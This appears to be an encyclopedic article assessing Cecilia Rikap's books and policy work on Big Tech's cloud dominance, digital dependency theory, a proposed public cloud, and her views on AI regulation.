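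*The Digital Innovation Race* described a race between the governments of the United States and China and between their largest technology companies. Rikap and Lundvall compared Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft with Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, and devoted a chapter to how Amazon and Microsoft were converging on the same AI technologies. They wrote in the opening chapter that AI patent applications grew 6.5-fold every year from 2011 to 2017, which must be wrong because it would mean a rise of about 75,000-fold. The factor of 6.5 probably applies to the whole period.

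The final chapter calls for digital public goods that people everywhere could use, wider public access to science and technology, and political activism to achieve these. Rikap and Lundvall had argued in 2020 that competition authorities should regulate the concentration of knowledge as well as of markets. They doubted that any country could do this alone against such large companies, and thought it would take a huge coordinated effort by countries other than the United States and China.

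## The cloud and digital dependency: her work and public role at UCL

At UCL, Rikap's focus shifted from who keeps the results of research to who owns the computers that everyone else needs. She published two books on this in 2026. The Buenos Aires publisher Caja Negra released *Teoría de la dependencia digital* ("Theory of Digital Dependency") first, and Verso published *The Rulers* on 4 August. El Cronista, an Argentine business newspaper, wrote that the Spanish book views corporations from the standpoint of countries, while the English one does the reverse.

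### Control without ownership

A cloud company rents out computing power, but it also sells databases, software and AI models, many of them made by other firms. The cloud is therefore also a marketplace, as Critical Takes' *Knowledge predators* (2026) stressed in its review of *The Rulers*. The company that runs it can see what sells, what customers combine and where demand is growing. Rikap calls this a "panoptic" view, a word she takes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman.

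Customers find it hard to leave a cloud provider. A hospital that has built its booking system around one company's database would have to rewrite the software, move the records and retrain its staff while still treating patients. Rivero (2026), in *Crítica del libro*, a review of the Spanish book, wrote that the cost of switching makes leaving practically impossible.

Customers also learn less than they would by running their own systems. In *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), written for the British think tank Common Wealth, Rikap argues that cloud services are black boxes, which an organisation can use for years without finding out how they work. Lundvall's idea of learning by using thus becomes a warning, because the supplier now does most of the learning.

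Large corporations accept these terms because they gain too. In her Oxford talk *Who rules the AI age?*, Rikap (2025) named Disney, Nestlé, Pfizer, Siemens, Toyota and Walmart among the companies that use Big Tech's clouds for research, branding, managing workers or planning supplies. They pay rent to the cloud companies and use the technology to strengthen their hold on their own industries.

Older monopolies tried to own their whole supply chain, but Christiaens, in *Big Tech and the rise of intellectual monopolies*, compared Google's parent company, Alphabet, to a film studio's shared universe. Someone might deal with YouTube, a university's AI ethics department and a town council without realising that all three are part of that universe.

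This comparison goes too far. Alphabet owns YouTube, but a council that rents Alphabet's servers still makes its own decisions. A town also depends on its electricity supplier, but the supplier doesn't choose how the town uses the power. Rikap has to show that cloud companies steer their customers as well as that the customers depend on them. Her best argument is about black boxes. She argues that if the US military doesn't understand the technology it relies on, it is less able to set its own strategy.

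### The evidence

According to Verso Books, Rikap based the book on 112 interviews with people at the world's largest companies. She also used data on patents, AI conferences, open-source software, venture capital and company takeovers. The interviews could fill a gap in her Amazon study, where the co-authored papers showed who had worked together but not who had chosen the research question. But people at the largest firms mostly see the relationship from the more powerful side. The publisher doesn't mention interviews with start-ups or universities, whose accounts would matter most for a claim about control.

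Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* (2026) put the three companies' combined share of the global public cloud market at around 65%. That is high, though they also compete with one another for customers.

In the Common Wealth report, Rikap gives more detailed figures for one customer, the US Department of Defense. The figures come from the government's spending database and cover contracts active in the 2025 fiscal year.

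| Company | Active contracts | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 153 | over $1.5 billion |
| Palantir | 53 | $1 billion |
| Amazon Web Services | 80 | over $573 million |
| Anduril | 83 | $515 million |
| Google | 11 | $18 million |

Such contracts matter a great deal to defence technology firms like Palantir and Anduril. But even if the department paid Microsoft the whole $1.5 billion in one year, that would be only about 0.5% of the company's annual revenue of about $282 billion. For Amazon, the share is below 0.1%. Rikap concludes that the cloud companies want political support more than money, particularly lighter rules at home and help against foreign regulators.

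The figures support the first half of this conclusion, that the companies could do without the money. The second half is an interpretation, though a reasonable one. Google gave the US government a temporary 71% discount, and President Trump has threatened tariffs against countries that tax or regulate US tech companies. Spending is also a poor measure of how much the military depends on a supplier. The Air Force's satellite control system runs on Amazon's cloud, and replacing that cloud would be much harder than the size of the contract suggests.

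The report also complicates the title of *The Rulers*. Jacobin quotes Rikap's statement that the three are "capable of controlling nearly every organization and nation reliant on AI", and calls it bold. Three weeks after the book came out, she attributed nearly the same power to a coalition of Big Tech and the US government, whose members she called "frenemies". Her examples include the government demanding 25% of Nvidia's chip sales to China and temporarily banning foreign use of some Anthropic models. She thinks the companies are gaining the upper hand as the public sector moves onto their clouds. She may be right, but this is a forecast, and a government that can stop a company from selling abroad still has a lot of power over it.

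### What about OpenAI and Anthropic?

Amazon and Microsoft don't make the strongest AI models. Critical Takes described OpenAI and Anthropic as the two leading developers, and in October 2026 it expected Anthropic's planned share sale to value the company at well over a trillion dollars. It seems odd to call a company of that size peripheral.

Rikap's answer is that a firm can lead in models and still depend on the cloud companies for money and computing power. She lists OpenAI among the firms that rely on their funding or clouds, and writes of the giants' "satellite start-ups". San Román (2026), in *Una lectura para la construcción de soberanía científica y tecnológica*, summarised the example in *Teoría*. Microsoft made its investments in OpenAI as cloud credit, so OpenAI had to spend them on Microsoft's own services. (San Román names Amazon's cloud here, evidently by mistake.)

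San Román also reports that OpenAI emerged within Microsoft's system. This is misleading, since OpenAI began in 2015 and Microsoft first invested in it in 2019.

*The real winners of the AI Race*, a study by the Dutch research centre SOMO, found a similar dependence among the 12 most valuable generative AI start-ups. Ten relied on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for infrastructure. Eleven used Nvidia's chips, so by this measure Nvidia's position is at least as strong as that of the three companies Rikap calls rulers, although she describes Nvidia mainly as their ally.

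A company can also depend on a supplier without taking orders from it. Anthropic gets computing power from all three cloud companies, sells through them and competes with them, as it acknowledges in its stock market filing. Like the universities that work with all three, it can turn one of them down, and it has more bargaining power than the universities because the cloud companies' customers want its models.

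In an article titled "Heads I Win, Tails I Win", Rikap makes a similar argument about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap, openly available models drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Within a month, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all offering its model on their clouds.

The title also describes a problem with the theory, which is that almost any result seems to confirm the cloud companies' power. If a start-up fails, they stay ahead, and if it succeeds, they collect its rent. It would count against the theory if a leading developer moved most of its work into its own data centres, or if the cloud companies had to keep improving their terms to retain developers. DeepSeek is already a partial exception, because anyone with enough chips can run its open models without paying the three cloud companies.

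### A new version of dependency theory

*Teoría* updates dependency theory, a Latin American school of thought from the second half of the twentieth century. Dependency theorists denied that poor countries were simply at an earlier stage of the path rich ones had taken. They divided the world into a centre that made machinery and technology and a periphery that sold raw materials to pay for them. They thought this exchange kept the periphery underdeveloped, so selling more raw materials wouldn't solve the problem.

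Like the older dependency theorists, Rikap argues that the relationship between centre and periphery causes underdevelopment. But she defines the centre as a few corporations and their home governments, rather than as whole countries. These corporations have the money and knowledge to absorb each new technology first, and they plan how it spreads. *Digital dependency* is her term for the position of countries whose states, firms and universities rely on technology that foreign corporations control.

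She also describes peripheral countries as suppliers of data and knowledge as well as natural resources, a pattern she calls *twin extractivism*. A data centre in Patagonia, for example, would use local energy and water while its owner collected data and research from the country.

Mercado Libre, the Argentine online marketplace, runs entirely on Amazon's cloud and pays more as it grows. According to Rivero, Rikap argues that the company recovers this cost from the small shops that sell through it. A local company's success can therefore increase the region's dependency. This is plausible, but a growing company also pays more for electricity and delivery. To show that the cloud is different, Rikap would need evidence that Amazon's share of the gains is rising, and the reviews give no figure for this.

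The book opens with President Javier Milei's claim in July 2024 that Argentina had everything it needed to become one of the world's four AI hubs. According to Ferullo's (2026) summary in *Reseña de Teoría de la dependencia digital*, Rikap replied that the promised productivity boom was a lie and the claimed supply of skilled workers was a half-truth. Milei also advertised cheap energy, water and a cold climate but did not mention the fall in real wages.

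Rikap told El Cronista that progressive governments in the region were also making the same mistakes, and the book takes examples from Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Uruguay. One example is Latam-GPT, a language model that Chile and Brazil launched in February 2026 with sixty institutions from fifteen countries. Its developers built it on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon representatives attended the launch with President Gabriel Boric of Chile. However, renting computers to train a model need not create lasting dependence. That depends more on whether the developers can run the finished model elsewhere and train the next one without Amazon.

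### Why she calls Europe a periphery

European governments and companies use the same three clouds as developing countries. Data centres use more than 20% of Ireland's electricity. In her interview with El Cronista, Rikap said that the United States and China now dictate how wealth accumulates globally and that Europe has to accept this. She admitted that she used the word "periphery" partly to give Europe's leaders a slap. Two years earlier, in *Intellectual monopolization on steroids*, Rikap (2024) had ranked Europe third in value captured from digital technologies, well behind the top two.

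The word "periphery" in its older sense fits Europe badly, because Europe is rich and exports advanced machinery, including the Dutch company ASML's machines for making the most advanced chips. Rikap's statement about the United States and China also brings countries back into a centre that she had defined mainly by corporations. She said in her Oxford talk that only these two states deal with Big Tech on more level terms, which suggests a way to reconcile the two definitions. A country would then belong to the periphery if its government can't bargain with the companies it depends on, however rich the country is.

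### A public cloud

Cédric Durand, whose work on value chains had helped widen the idea of intellectual monopoly, became one of Rikap's main partners in policy work. They had argued in *Intellectual monopoly capitalism*, published in Social Europe, that antitrust tools could not control Big Tech. In December 2024, they published a fuller plan with Edemilson Paraná, Paolo Gerbaudo and Paris Marx, the host of Tech Won't Save Us.

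In *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* (2024), Rikap, Durand and colleagues proposed a public "digital stack" covering every layer from data centres to the services people use. According to the abstract on P2P Foundation's *Digital Stack for People and the Planet*, non-profit international consortia under democratic control would provide the computing infrastructure. The stack would also include universal platforms such as search engines. States could offer people training and jobs in building and running it.

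In *The Rulers*, Rikap proposes a public cloud run by an autonomous international body, starting with healthcare and funded by a tax on the profits of intellectual monopolies. In the Common Wealth report, she suggests building it from state-owned telecommunications and software companies in places such as Brazil, Uruguay, Vietnam and parts of Europe. Governments would buy from it and halt the construction of new private hyperscale data centres. They would also tax private cloud companies' extraction of data and use of electricity and water. Unions, civil society organisations and experts would help govern the system.

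She has considered two cheaper remedies. Competition law works best within a single market, but the cloud companies' power crosses industries and doesn't require ownership. Open-source software might have been enough in the 1990s, when people ran programs on their own machines, but the large companies have since built it into their own systems. Open-source developers often still need to rent cloud services to run their programs.

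Cost is the most serious problem for her plan. Jacobin reports that most companies and states that tried to bypass the three gave up because of the expense and the risk of falling behind technologically. This supports her account of dependency but also shows how hard it would be to end. In response, Rikap proposes starting with one area of public administration, which would be cheaper and would guarantee the new system a customer.

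The politics look no easier. According to Rikap, Trump threatened the European Union in June 2026 with 100% tariffs if it agreed on a common digital tax. Some of her proposed partners also fit poorly with democratic control. Vietnam, for example, is a one-party state, and she doesn't explain how independent organisations would help govern a system that Vietnam partly owned.

When El Cronista asked which country had achieved digital sovereignty, Rikap said there was none. Pressed for examples, she asked why people always needed to see whether an idea had already worked for someone else. She has a point, since no new institution could meet that requirement. But a government deciding whether to move its hospitals to a public cloud would want a smaller trial first.

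### What reviewers have said

Most reviewers praised the books. Penguin Random House quotes Ben Tarnoff of the New York Review of Books, who called *The Rulers* the most comprehensive picture yet of how "our new sovereigns" use their power, and Alex Shephard of The New Republic, who found it persuasive about the limits of anti-monopoly tactics. Publishers choose the most favourable lines to quote. Mariana Mazzucato, who also recommends the book, directs the institute where Rikap works. San Román, Rivero and Ferullo were all favourable to *Teoría*.

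Critical Takes, which supports Rikap, observed that only two years earlier the US government had wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser to loosen the company's hold on search, and that AI was now changing the search market and threatening Google's profits. It concluded that regulators were too slow. The example could also show that a dominant position is less secure than Rikap believes, although Google is one of the companies developing the AI.

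None of the three Argentine reviewers questioned the book's economics of work. According to Rivero, Rikap argues that generative AI replaces translators, illustrators and programmers, while productivity gains stay within the digital sector. In the Common Wealth report, she cites Daron Acemoglu's 2024 projection that AI would raise productivity across the economy by less than 0.53% over ten years. Both claims can be true only if AI is hardly cheaper than the workers it replaces, or if it replaces few workers overall. The projection also assumed AI tools much weaker than those of 2026.

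### Advice, campaigns and grants

Rikap began advising governments before she joined UCL. In 2021, she advised the international affairs unit of Argentina's finance ministry on digital capitalism and the financing of intangible assets. That year she also joined a team that studied the supply of new industrial technologies for a council at the production ministry. From 2022 to 2023, she advised the health ministry on rules for digital healthcare, the field where she later proposed starting the public cloud.

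In 2023, Hillary Greene, special counsel for competition policy at the US Federal Trade Commission, contacted Rikap and met her to discuss intellectual monopoly, Big Tech and the cloud. In 2024, Rikap taught at Brazil's national school of public administration and recommended policies to the Brazilian government. She also served on UNESCO's high-level expert group on AI governance in 2024 and 2025, and gave expert advice to a European Commission discussion on using AI in science.

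Some of her work is openly partisan. In 2024, she belonged to the AI group of the Institut La Boétie, the think tank of the French left-wing party La France Insoumise. That September, she joined other economists and academics in an open letter supporting Brazil's digital sovereignty during its dispute with Elon Musk's social network X. In February 2026, she spoke in the Spanish parliament at an event on taxation and AI organised by the left-wing party Más Madrid.

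These activities show who wanted to hear from her, but Rikap doesn't name a law, regulation or public contract that resulted from them. The European Parliament helped pay for her FEPS policy brief, *A Progressive Roadmap for Expanding European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), but the brief carries a notice that it does not represent the parliament's view.

Her largest listed grant is £294,000 from Luminate, a foundation established by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. It funds "AI for whom and for what purposes?", a project she leads, for 2025–2027. Her earlier funding was much smaller, such as the €14,500 she received from IFRIS for a project on intellectual monopoly in 2023–2024.

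### AI regulation and risk

Rikap's main complaint about AI regulation is that it covers how people use AI and leaves its production to the companies. In the Common Wealth report, she makes this criticism of President Biden's 2023 executive order, which did not make companies disclose their training data or model parameters. She argues that Big Tech had lobbied for this approach, and quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, recommending that regulation start from applications such as healthcare and education. Her description omits the order's important requirement that developers of the most powerful models report their training plans and safety test results to the government. She did think the order placed some limits on the companies before Trump revoked it in January 2025. She also counts the European Commission's decision to delay enforcement of its AI Act as a victory for Big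 Tech and the US government.

The dangers she discusses in the report are surveillance, military use, inequality, environmental damage and the concentration of decisions in a few hands. She warns that using AI in war becomes more dangerous when armed forces don't understand the systems they have bought. She doesn't discuss in the report whether advanced AI could escape human control.
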